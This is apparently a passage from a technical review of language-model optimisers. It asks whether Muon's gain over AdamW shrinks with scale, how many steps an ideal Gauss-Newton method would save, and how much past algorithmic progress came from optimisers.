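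The exponent can change, as it did when transformers replaced LSTMs, but the change can be much smaller than 20%. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) measured a change that came from network design. Adding layers to a transformer during training gave a gain of 1.55 over a standard transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. These figures imply an exponent only about 5% larger, enough to double a gain over a millionfold increase in compute. Chen and colleagues class Muon's advantage over AdamW as a constant factor, but they base this on earlier studies, not their own measurements.

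### Does the gain shrink?

Those earlier studies disagree. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, the token speed-up of the best matrix-based optimisers fell from about 1.4 at 130 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, Muon and SOAP no longer had a significant lead over NAdamW. Muon's slightly lower loss did not lead to higher benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

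A fall from 1.4 to 1.1 over this range corresponds to an exponent about 5% smaller than AdamW's. If the trend continued, the gain would vanish at about 3 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and similarly forecast that Muon would perform slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla-optimal training length.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. They trained Llama-style models with the same widths and depths as Wen's, and Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain shrank quickly only when they used the same learning rate and weight decay at every size.

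The learning-rate rule μP (maximal update parameterisation) is designed to make each step change a layer's output by a similar amount at every width. Adam changes every parameter by about the learning rate. On inputs similar to those that produced the gradient, the effects of these changes add up instead of cancelling, so tripling the number of inputs to a layer triples the change in its output. Adam's learning rate must therefore be inversely proportional to the width. Muon's orthogonalised update limits how much a layer's output can change, so for square matrices its learning rate can stay the same as width grows.

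Qiu and colleagues found that the best value of ηλ, the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step, is inversely proportional to the model's width for all the optimisers they tested. AdamW follows this rule if λ stays fixed, because its η already falls as width grows. Muon's η does not fall, so the engineer has to lower λ instead. These models go from a width of 512 to 1,536, which means cutting λ to a third.

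The wrong rule for scaling hyperparameters can make a steady gain shrink as models grow. When Qiu and colleagues used the rule that suits AdamW for Muon, lowering both learning rate and weight decay as width increased, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1. Wen and colleagues measured a similar gain at 1.2 billion.

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 20 to 160 | 20 |
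| Batch size | At least 400,000 tokens, tuned | About 120,000 tokens, fixed |
| Settings for large models | Formulas fitted to sweeps on smaller models | Theoretical rules applied to a tuned 190-million-parameter model |
| Muon's weight-decay strength λ | The same at every size | Lower in wider models |
| Check at the largest size | Full sweep for AdamW | Learning rate and weight decay doubled and halved for every optimiser |
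| Gain measured in | Tokens | FLOP, without the optimiser's own |
| Gain at the largest size | About 1.1 | About 1.4 |

The most suspect difference is the treatment of weight decay. Wen and colleagues kept Muon's weight decay fixed because one value seemed to suit every model size in their sweeps, but they counted a value as good enough if its loss was within 0.0064 of the best. Judging by how much their 520-million-parameter models gained from extra data, a loss difference of that size is equivalent to about 8% to 10% of the tokens. The sweeps could therefore have missed a drift in Muon's best weight decay, which would have grown at 1.2 billion parameters.

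A small error could explain the decline. On the same models, speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 0.016 in loss. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point: with a compute exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss looks like a 40% change in compute.

Batch size is a less likely explanation. Matrix-based optimisers benefit more from large batches, so the smaller batches should have reduced the gain that Qiu and colleagues found. How they count computation matters a little more. With batches this small, Muon's orthogonalisation adds about 6% to the arithmetic at the largest width, and including it would lower a gain of 1.4 to about 1.3.

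They also found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was 9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. If the model and data penalties shrink at similar rates, an optimiser that gets 1.3 times as much from each token should lower the best ratio by a factor of 1.3, which is almost exactly the drop they found. This supports a gain well above 1.1, though it doesn't show how the gain changes with scale.

The decline is more likely due to a tuning error than to a real loss of efficiency, because Qiu and colleagues checked Muon's settings at the largest size. But their speed-up experiment covered only a threefold range of widths, and they warn that the learning-rate rule may need correcting when width changes more than tenfold. They also had to modify SOAP and Shampoo to precondition blocks of fixed size so that the best learning rate wouldn't drift.

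### An experiment that could settle it

The test that needs the least compute would repeat Wen's Muon runs at 1.2 billion parameters with several lower values of weight decay. If the loss fell by about 0.016, the shrinking gain would have been due to poor tuning. If no setting helped, the disagreement would have to come from some other difference between the studies, such as the data or the batch size.

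A pair of models with 7 billion parameters would separate the two forecasts more clearly, since one trend predicts a token speed-up of about 1.4 and the other slightly less than 1. But the comparison would need careful measurement, because a speed-up of 1.4 lowers the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens by only about 0.008, according to the law that Volkova and colleagues fitted to AdamW. Each optimiser would need its own hyperparameter sweeps at full size and several random seeds.

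The test should also include longer runs. Wen and colleagues note that some language models train on more than 50 times the Chinchilla ratio. Since the gain in their benchmark increased with data per parameter, training on that much data could offset a decline in the gain as models grow.

### Do optimisers have different exponents?

Volkova and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law to each optimiser, but these fits could not show whether the savings last as models grow. Over the narrow range of model sizes they had the budget to train, a larger exponent with a larger coefficient gives almost the same curve as a smaller exponent with a smaller coefficient.

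Their separate fits give an irreducible loss E of 2.11 for AdamW, 1.90 for Muon and 1.80 for Scion, although all three trained on the same text and should share one value. Part of each optimiser's advantage must be ending up in E, so the fitted exponents are not reliable either. The forecast for 7 billion parameters by Wen and colleagues has the same weakness, because it also used separate laws.

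Volkova and colleagues' law with shared exponents treats each optimiser's advantage as a constant, so it cannot show whether that advantage changes with model size. Muon's constant was 2.08 on the OLMo family but 1.41 on the Llama family, so a token multiplier measured on one design and data set may not apply to another. Their theory gives accelerated gradient descent a better exponent, and they reconcile this with the shared exponent by assuming a different conversion between theoretical and measured loss for each optimiser.

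Two studies of much simpler models reach opposite conclusions.

| Study | Setting | What the exponent describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkova and colleagues | Transformers, 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, 30 to 200 tokens per parameter | Loss against data and model size | Separate exponents too uncertain to compare |
| Ramani and Jain | Regression on up to 5,000 fixed random features | Loss against model size | 0.12 to 0.31, depending on the optimiser |
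| Lee and colleagues | One layer that classifies inputs | Best loss against data | About one third for all seven optimisers |

Ramani and Jain's wide range comes from comparing plain gradient descent with an ideal method. Their stand-ins for AdamW and Muon, with exponents of 0.16 and 0.31, are more relevant here. If language models behaved this way, Muon's advantage, measured in model size, would have grown about sixfold between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but nobody has seen growth like that.

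One possible reason is that gradient descent and the stand-ins for AdamW and Muon had 2,000 steps at every model size, while the ideal method solved the regression directly. Gradient descent would eventually reach nearly the same solution in this kind of regression, so its poor exponent reflects how far it fell short in 2,000 steps. More steps could narrow the gap. The gap also depended on the data. It was 0.06 when the data varied by similar amounts in many directions, and around 0.2 when a few directions dominated, as Ramani and Jain believe they do in language.

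*Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) compares SGD, Adam, Muon, sign descent and three methods between SGD and Adam on a model of a language model's output layer. A fixed "teacher" matrix assigns each random input to one of 128 classes, and a "student" matrix learns from a stream of new examples to predict the class.

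They split the student's loss into two parts. One part is high when its weights are too small, which makes its predictions too cautious. The other is high when its weights point in the wrong direction. A higher learning rate makes the weights grow faster but adds noise to their direction, so it lowers the first part of the loss and raises the second. Each part falls as a power of the number of steps:

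| Optimiser | Exponent for size of weights | Exponent for direction |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Adam | 0.48 | 0.08 |

Adam improves the size of the weights faster than SGD but corrects their direction much more slowly. For all seven optimisers, twice the size exponent plus the direction exponent came to about 1, so an optimiser that improves the size faster corrects the direction more slowly.

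Lee and colleagues then asked how low a loss each method could reach with D examples if the learning rate and batch size were retuned for every D. SGD's best learning rate hardly changed with D, while Adam's fell roughly as D^(−1/4). With this retuning, the lowest loss fell as D^(−0.341) for both methods. Learning-rate schedules lowered the coefficient of this power law but didn't change the exponent.

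The result also shows that poor tuning can be mistaken for a bad exponent. If Adam's learning rate stays fixed, the error in direction eventually dominates, and ten times more data reduces that error by only 17%, whereas with retuning it reduces the whole loss by 54%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a similar tuning problem is behind the shrinking gains on language models. But a single layer has no hidden features to learn, so the shared exponent of one third may not hold for a full transformer.

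The language-model runs limit how much the exponents could differ. In the experiment of Qiu and colleagues, training compute grew about 54-fold between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Over that range, an exponent 20% larger than AdamW's would have raised a gain of 1.4 to about 3.1, which they could not have missed. An exponent 2% larger would have raised it to only about 1.5, which they might have missed. But even over a millionfold increase in compute, a 2% larger exponent would multiply the gain by just 1.3, unless the exponent changes at larger scale.

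### Trillion-token runs at NVIDIA

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) tested the optimisers on much larger runs at NVIDIA. Its two main models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. One has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for any token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, about 35 times as much as Wen and colleagues' largest run.

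On the 30-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW at the same batch size of 25 million tokens. On the larger model, Muon with batches of up to 50 million tokens also finished with a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million, in about half as many steps. Benchmark scores were less consistent.

| Average score | 30 billion: Muon | 30 billion: AdamW | 72 billion: Muon, double batch | 72 billion: AdamW |
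|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62.23 | 62.22 | 63.48 | 58.97 |
| Mathematics | 82.52 | 79.65 | 80.79 | 84.04 |
| Common sense | 82.38 | 81.89 | 83.31 | 82.66 |

These runs suggest that Muon still has an advantage at a few billion parameters, where the shrinking trend would imply it has none. They do not show whether the speed-up factor is closer to 1.1 or 1.4, because Khona and colleagues report only losses and scores.

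The comparison on the larger model also gave Muon an advantage. Muon's batch size started at 2 million tokens and grew in stages, while AdamW used 25 million throughout. Since the critical batch size is small at the start of training, the gradual increase probably saved some tokens by itself. Running both optimizers with the same schedule would show how much of the gain came from Muon.

The choice of learning rate may have put Muon at a disadvantage. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate so that its updates had the same typical size as AdamW's, rather than tuning each optimiser separately. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is the wrong way to adjust Muon as models become wider.

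SOAP needed changes before it worked at this scale. The standard version refreshes its eigenvectors only about every ten steps, and each refresh leaves out the latest gradient. With large batches, this caused oscillations in a 621-million-parameter model and made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by refreshing the eigenvectors at every step with the current gradient, and they improved stability further with a different estimate of the gradient statistics. The revised SOAP reached a slightly lower loss than Muon on another 30-billion-parameter model, in tests with batches of up to about 100 million tokens. However, refreshing at every step adds computation, so the revised SOAP may not reach a given loss in less time than Muon.

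Large batches make Muon's extra arithmetic almost negligible. Khona and colleagues used 16 Newton–Schulz passes instead of the usual five, but at a width of 4,096 and a batch of 25 million tokens, these still add less than 0.3% to the training arithmetic. The percentage is higher for a mixture of experts, because Muon updates every expert while each token uses only a few. Even if this multiplies the overhead by nine on the 72-billion-parameter model, it stays below 3%. Communication between chips can add more overhead than the arithmetic, since Muon needs whole matrices that large clusters normally split up. NVIDIA's software assigns complete layers to each chip and sends the updated parameters while the next computation is running.

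### Muon in production

Kimi K2 was trained with MuonClip, a variant of Muon. Wen and colleagues call the model a notable exception among recent large models, most of which still used AdamW. Kimi K2 and GLM-5 show that Muon can train a competitive model at full scale, which small benchmarks cannot establish.

This run does not show how much compute Muon saved. Measuring that would require training the same model again with a well-tuned AdamW, which few developers would pay for at this size. Developers may also choose Muon for other reasons, such as its tolerance of large batches or its lower memory use. With a trillion parameters, it needs about 4 terabytes less than AdamW at full precision.

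Even a small speed-up could justify the change. If a training run costs $100 million, cutting its hours by a factor of 1.1 saves about $9 million, and cutting them by a factor of 1.4 saves about $29 million. A developer who expected either saving would have good reason to switch, so adoption doesn't show which side of the dispute is right.

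## How much would an ideal second-order method save?

SOAP and Muon approximate a network's curvature using little compute. Training with the exact curvature would show how much efficiency is lost by approximating it, even if it took too much compute for ordinary use. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this with two small language models, using a method that needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. That is far more than the factor of 1.1 to 1.4 by which matrix-based optimisers beat AdamW in the careful tests, but those tests counted tokens or FLOP, and taking fewer steps doesn't necessarily reduce either.

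### From Newton to Gauss-Newton

Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient g by the inverse of the Hessian H, works if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If it curves downwards in any direction, the Newton step can increase the loss.

The Gauss-Newton method avoids this by leaving out part of the Hessian. Let z be the network's outputs, which in a language model are the scores of all possible next tokens. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_ℓ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For one example, the Hessian is

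H = Jᵀ H_ℓ J + Σₐ (∂ℓ/∂zₐ) ∇²zₐ

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It contains the curvature of the loss function but treats the network as linear in its parameters. The sum after it contains the network's own curvature. Cross-entropy is convex in the network's outputs, so G never has negative curvature.

A network with a single parameter w, an output of w² and a target of 1 has a loss of ½(w² − 1)². At w = 0.3 the loss is 0.41 and the gradient is −0.546, so w should increase. The Gauss-Newton part of the curvature is 0.36 and the rest is −1.82, for a total of −1.46. Newton's method divides the gradient by −1.46, which moves w down to −0.07 and raises the loss to 0.49. Gauss-Newton divides by 0.36, which moves w up to 1.82. This is the right direction but much too far, so the loss rises to 2.65. Half of that step would have ended at 1.06, with a loss of 0.007. A line search finds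 such a fraction by trying several and keeping the best.

Gauss-Newton often trains networks better than Newton's method, even though it looks like a cruder version of it. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Error whitening* by following the prediction errors instead of the parameters. Under gradient descent, the rate at which an error shrinks depends on how the parameters influence the outputs. Gauss-Newton cancels that influence. In the ideal case, where the network can adjust every prediction independently, all errors shrink at the same rate under cross-entropy. In their tests on small problems in regression, physics and dynamic programming, Gauss-Newton beat Newton's method, Adam and Muon. They had set the Hessian's negative curvatures to zero, so uphill steps like those in the example cannot be why Newton's method did worse.

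### Taking the step without the matrix

G is as large as the Hessian. For a model with 150 million parameters, it would fill the memory of more than a million 80-gigabyte chips. Inverting G by standard methods would take more than a million times as much arithmetic as training the model on 3 billion tokens.

Fortunately, the step can be found without G itself. The Gauss-Newton step is the change δ that minimises the quadratic function

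g·δ + ½ δᵀGδ

because the slope of this function, g + Gδ, is zero at δ = −G⁻¹g. An algorithm that minimises it in small steps needs only the product Gδ, which it can compute from right to left. Jδ is the predicted change in the outputs, H_ℓ turns this into a change in the loss's slopes at the outputs, and backpropagation carries the result back to the parameters. Nothing larger than the network itself has to be stored.

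*Nexus* (2026) calls even exact products with the Hessian prohibitive in practical language-model training, partly because they often do not work with FlashAttention, the standard memory-saving code for attention layers.

### The experiment

Abreu and colleagues trained Llama-style models of 45 million and 150 million parameters on web text. Each Gauss-Newton step had four parts:

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its current parameters.
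2. Replace the cross-entropy of that linear network with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature.
3. Run Muon on the quadratic for N small steps, each with a new batch. For the larger model, an inner batch held 128 sequences, or about 131,000 tokens.
4. Measure the true loss at five fractions of the resulting move, from the whole down to a quarter, and keep the best.

The batch size of the whole step is the total amount of data used in its N inner steps, so a batch of 240 million tokens covers about 1,830 Muon steps.

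They also tested a layerwise version, which solves a separate quadratic problem for each layer with the other layers held fixed. It then merges the results and runs a line search that allows much smaller fractions. The baselines were AdamW, Muon and SOAP, and every run began from a checkpoint trained with AdamW on 5% of the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens.

The main test measured how many steps the 150-million-parameter model needed to reach a loss of 3.25. Each method was run with batches above its critical batch size, so larger batches would hardly have reduced the number of steps. The token counts below are steps times batch size.

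| Method | Batch size in tokens | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | About 860 | About 35 billion |

The gain was a factor of 5.4 over SOAP and 16 over Muon. The layerwise version needed 3.7 times fewer steps than SOAP by these counts, although the paper's text gives 3.4. Relations between layers therefore seem to matter little. SOAP and Muon also treat each layer separately, so most of their shortfall must come from approximating the curvature within each layer too roughly.

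Another variant kept the full cross-entropy loss instead of its quadratic approximation and performed about as well as Gauss-Newton. This suggests that approximating the loss function more accurately would help little, at least while the network itself is linearised.

### Steps saved and data saved

SOAP and full Gauss-Newton used the same batch size, so Gauss-Newton also needed 5.4 times fewer tokens in this test. But SOAP wastes most of its data at 240 million tokens per batch, so anyone trying to save data would run it with smaller batches.

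In a fairer test of data efficiency, every method trained on 3 billion tokens at a range of batch sizes. SOAP and Gauss-Newton performed about equally with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton did better with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached a lower loss than both, 3.4, when its batches were 1.2 million tokens. Gauss-Newton therefore keeps more of its data efficiency as batches grow, but has no clear advantage in data efficiency at smaller batch sizes.

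The experiment's design makes a saving in data unlikely. Because the inner loop runs Muon on an approximation of the loss, Abreu and colleagues expect it to do no better than Muon with the same small batches on the true loss, and they treat that run as the bound on their method's performance. This expectation is reasonable but unproven, and it means the experiment was not designed to find a method that learns more from each token.

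The relation between batch size and steps, S = S_min + E_min/B, separates possible savings in steps from possible savings in tokens. A better preconditioner can lower S_min, the minimum number of steps, but it may leave E_min, the minimum number of tokens, unchanged, because E_min reflects noise in the data. In the earlier example of a model that needs at least 10,000 steps and 10 billion tokens, a method that cut S_min by a factor of 5.4 without changing E_min would lower the minimum to about 1,850 steps but still need at least 10 billion tokens.

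| Batch size in tokens | Steps, old method | Steps, new method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 101,900 | 1.08 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 11,900 | 1.7 |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 2,900 | 3.9 |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 2,000 | 5.2 |

A laboratory short of compute would use small batches, since they waste the fewest tokens. At 100,000 tokens per batch, the new method needs about 7% less data than the old one. If it uses 1.5 times as much compute per token, the whole run takes about 40% more compute, and the laboratory would do better to keep the old method.

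A laboratory with plenty of chips but little time, however, can spread batches of 10 million tokens over a large cluster and finish in 2,900 steps instead of 11,000. This shortens the run if each step takes less than 3.9 times as long as before.

The method of Abreu and colleagues fails this condition by a wide margin. Its 54 steps contain about 99,000 Muon steps in total, which must run one after another. SOAP's 292 steps have no inner loop, and a large cluster could process each batch in parallel, so with unlimited chips SOAP would finish far sooner. The Gauss-Newton method would save time as well as steps only if each of its steps took less than 5.4 times as long as a SOAP step.

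Gauss-Newton also takes more chip time than one figure in the paper suggests. Abreu and colleagues describe their implementation as roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training. But they also report that the 3-billion-token runs took 6 to 20 hours on one chip with ordinary optimisers and one to three days on four chips with Gauss-Newton, which is about 15 times as many chip-hours. Their appendix includes efficient code that adds only one forward pass to each inner step, or about a third more arithmetic. That is consistent with the 1.5 figure, so the recorded runs probably used slower code.

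Changing the batch size during training can save time without the extra computation of a second-order method. *Seesaw* (2025) describes a schedule that increases the batch size at points where the learning rate would normally fall. At or below the critical batch size, the schedule reached the same loss with the same number of FLOPs in about 36% less sequential running time.

### Does the result bound the headroom?

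Abreu and colleagues are right to call their result a practical upper bound on the number of steps, since 54 steps are enough and the best method therefore needs no more. They also call it a practical lower bound for any second-order method, but that does not follow, because another method might need fewer than 54.

Some evidence suggests that fewer steps would be enough. The choice of inner optimiser made a large difference, and so did starting each inner run from the end point of the previous one. An exact solution would not depend on either, so Abreu and colleagues conclude that they were probably not finding the exact Gauss-Newton step.

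The precise step may not be the best use of curvature. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) constructs a non-convex version of logistic regression on which Adam's scaling converges faster than Gauss-Newton's, even with exact gradients and ideal coordinates. Gauss-Newton needs a low learning rate to stay stable far from the solution, which then slows it down near the solution. The proof assumes that the learning rate never rises, whereas a line search can lengthen the step again, so the two studies are compatible.

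The useful size of a single step also depends on how long the approximation stays accurate. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, using a network of similar size, also trained on 3 billion tokens. They saved the network after every tenth of the run and continued training from each saved copy using a quadratic approximation of the loss, like the one in Gauss-Newton. The table shows how long the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%, with batches of 64 sequences.

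| Starting point, share of run completed | Accurate for, share of whole run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 8.4% |

With batches of 120 million tokens, each Gauss-Newton step covers 4% of a 3-billion-token run. For most of training, the quadratic approximation to the loss is not accurate over that long a step, which may be why the line search was essential and why such large batches still wasted some data. Even an inaccurate approximation can give a useful direction. In the main test, Gauss-Newton brought the loss below 3.75 within ten steps, when the other methods had barely improved.

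The size of the gap is uncertain for other reasons too. Abreu and colleagues tuned Gauss-Newton by hand at 150 million parameters and ran only a limited search for SOAP at the largest batch size. They did not test Shampoo, which Dang and colleagues found reached a loss 0.021 lower than SOAP's at 2 million tokens per batch. A stronger baseline could shrink the factor of 5.4, while a more exact inner solution could raise it. The two models tested are also too small to show whether the factor would grow or shrink at billions of parameters.

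Results from other kinds of network give further reason for caution. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* studies a special class of networks in which the exact step is practical to compute, and finds that networks trained with it generalise poorly. Abreu and colleagues measured loss on held-out text, so their comparison already accounts for generalisation in short language-model runs.

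The experiment therefore suggests that small models trained with very large batches could be trained in at least 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP takes. It doesn't estimate how much less data they could use. A procedure that chose better examples, returned to the hard ones or didn't use gradients might need fewer tokens, but these results provide no evidence either way.

### Attempts at a cheaper version

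The layerwise result is the more practical target because a layerwise method doesn't have to track relations between layers. Several papers from 2026 work toward it. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) adds curvature information to Muon by recording the typical sizes and correlations of each layer's inputs and of the gradients it receives in the backward pass. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) rewrites Newton and Gauss-Newton steps as a control problem in which each layer is one stage.

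*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) measures how well existing preconditioners match the exact Gauss-Newton matrix of each layer in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). SOAP matched best of the six tested, with a score about twice Muon's and six times Adam's. The match depended more on the input side of each weight matrix than on the output side, so the proposed optimiser drops SOAP's output rotation. It also compresses the running average of squared gradients, which reduced the optimiser's memory by 18% on larger GPT-2 models and changed the loss by at most 0.01.

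These methods reduce the overhead of using curvature, but there is no evidence yet that any of them comes near the layerwise version's 78 steps. Kakade's talk on this work, *Adam, Gauss–Newton, and What's Left on the Table for Second-Order Preconditioning*, still lists scalable optimisers of this kind among the open questions.

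## How much of past algorithmic progress came from optimisers?

In the decade before 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given quality fell, perhaps by a factor of thousands. The most detailed reconstruction of the period found that switching from SGD to AdamW reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. If better optimisers had caused much of the fall, we would have more reason to expect further gains from them.

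### Fixed targets and residuals

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a result and track how much training compute researchers need to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012. By 2019, newer networks could match it with 44 times less compute, so the requirement halved about every 15 months. The true gain may be larger, because Hernandez and Brown barely tuned the newer networks for such a modest target and believed their copy of AlexNet started from better initial weights than the original.

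The halving time depends on the accuracy target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated halving times of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80% and 0.7 months for 88%, which was close to the best result at the time.

The other approach estimates how much performance should have improved from compute alone and attributes the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied it to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that each parameter and each token became more valuable at a constant yearly rate:

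effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

They then fitted the rates a and b to the models' losses. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that rate would give a gain of about 22,000×, while the compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000× figure a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows a gain that large, partly because nobody in 2014 trained models as large as those of 2023. The figure also includes gains from better training text, which their method can't separate from gains from better use of the same text.

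### Faster estimates from recent models

Later estimates are higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. Within three families of Llama models, where the training method stayed the same, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by an average of 0.168. Among leading models, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the 0.168 figure is based on only twelve models, and the yearly factor would be 4 using Llama 2 alone or 20 using Llama 3.1 alone.

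MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest training compute of any model that had so far reached each of a series of fixed capability levels. This compute fell by a median of 16× a year, or 60× in a weighted average. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how little compute others need to repeat a result, which is easier than achieving it first. For example, later developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used for the large one.

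The rates for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. In the comments on the full post, a critic attributed the high average to two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. Removing them lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given |
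| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the highest capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including fine-tuning after pre-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

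The last row is a personal best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these estimates. The review argues that algorithms alone cannot account for such rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. The review attributes most of the gain to better data and to a few innovations that save more compute at larger scale.

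### Whitfill's objection

All of these estimates except the one for AlexNet rely on models that developers chose to train, which creates a problem that Whitfill (2025) describes in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 2024 study assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms in a given year. In reality, some laboratories have better algorithms than others, which may affect how much data and compute they use.

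Statistical estimates understate algorithmic progress if laboratories with better algorithms also train on more data, because some of the gain from the algorithms is attributed to the data. They overstate it if laboratories use less data because their algorithms are better. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced an estimate of 93%.

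One comparison suggests that the 2024 study greatly overestimated progress. It estimated that loss falls with data at an exponent of only 0.04, but the exponent is about 0.37 in controlled experiments. The logarithmic rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so correcting it would make that rate about nine times smaller. Applied to the whole estimate, the correction would reduce 2.8× a year to about 1.12×, and 22,000× over nine years to about 3×.

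A correction this large is hard to believe, since the move from older networks to transformers alone cut the compute needed by more than 3×. Whitfill calls it a first pass and lists other possible reasons for the gap between the exponents. The analysis still shows that few conclusions can be drawn from the 22,000× figure, and Whitfill recommends experiments that change the algorithm and hold everything else fixed.

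### Taking a modern transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative. They retuned the learning rate for each change and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
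|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of normalisation (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09× |
| One learning-rate schedule instead of another | Under 1.05× |
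| AdamW instead of Adam | Negligible |

The optimiser is among the most valuable single components here, though its gain is still small compared with 22,000×.

The individual gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured advantage was only 1.33×. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer. Multiplying the gains gave a predicted advantage of 21.7×, but they measured 7.9×.

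They compare replacing one component at a time to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Replacing single components can exaggerate each one's contribution in the same way. The exact shortfall is uncertain, because the measured advantages come from fitted curves. Individual training runs gave advantages of 2.7× over the retro transformer and 5.9× over the LSTM.

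The optimiser plays no part in any of these combined figures, because Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTM and both transformers with AdamW.

### Why the gains grew with scale

Even with published estimates for better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixtures of experts, the gains at small scale total less than 100×. To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They fitted a power law to the best loss at each compute budget, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9.

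| Network | Exponent of loss against compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

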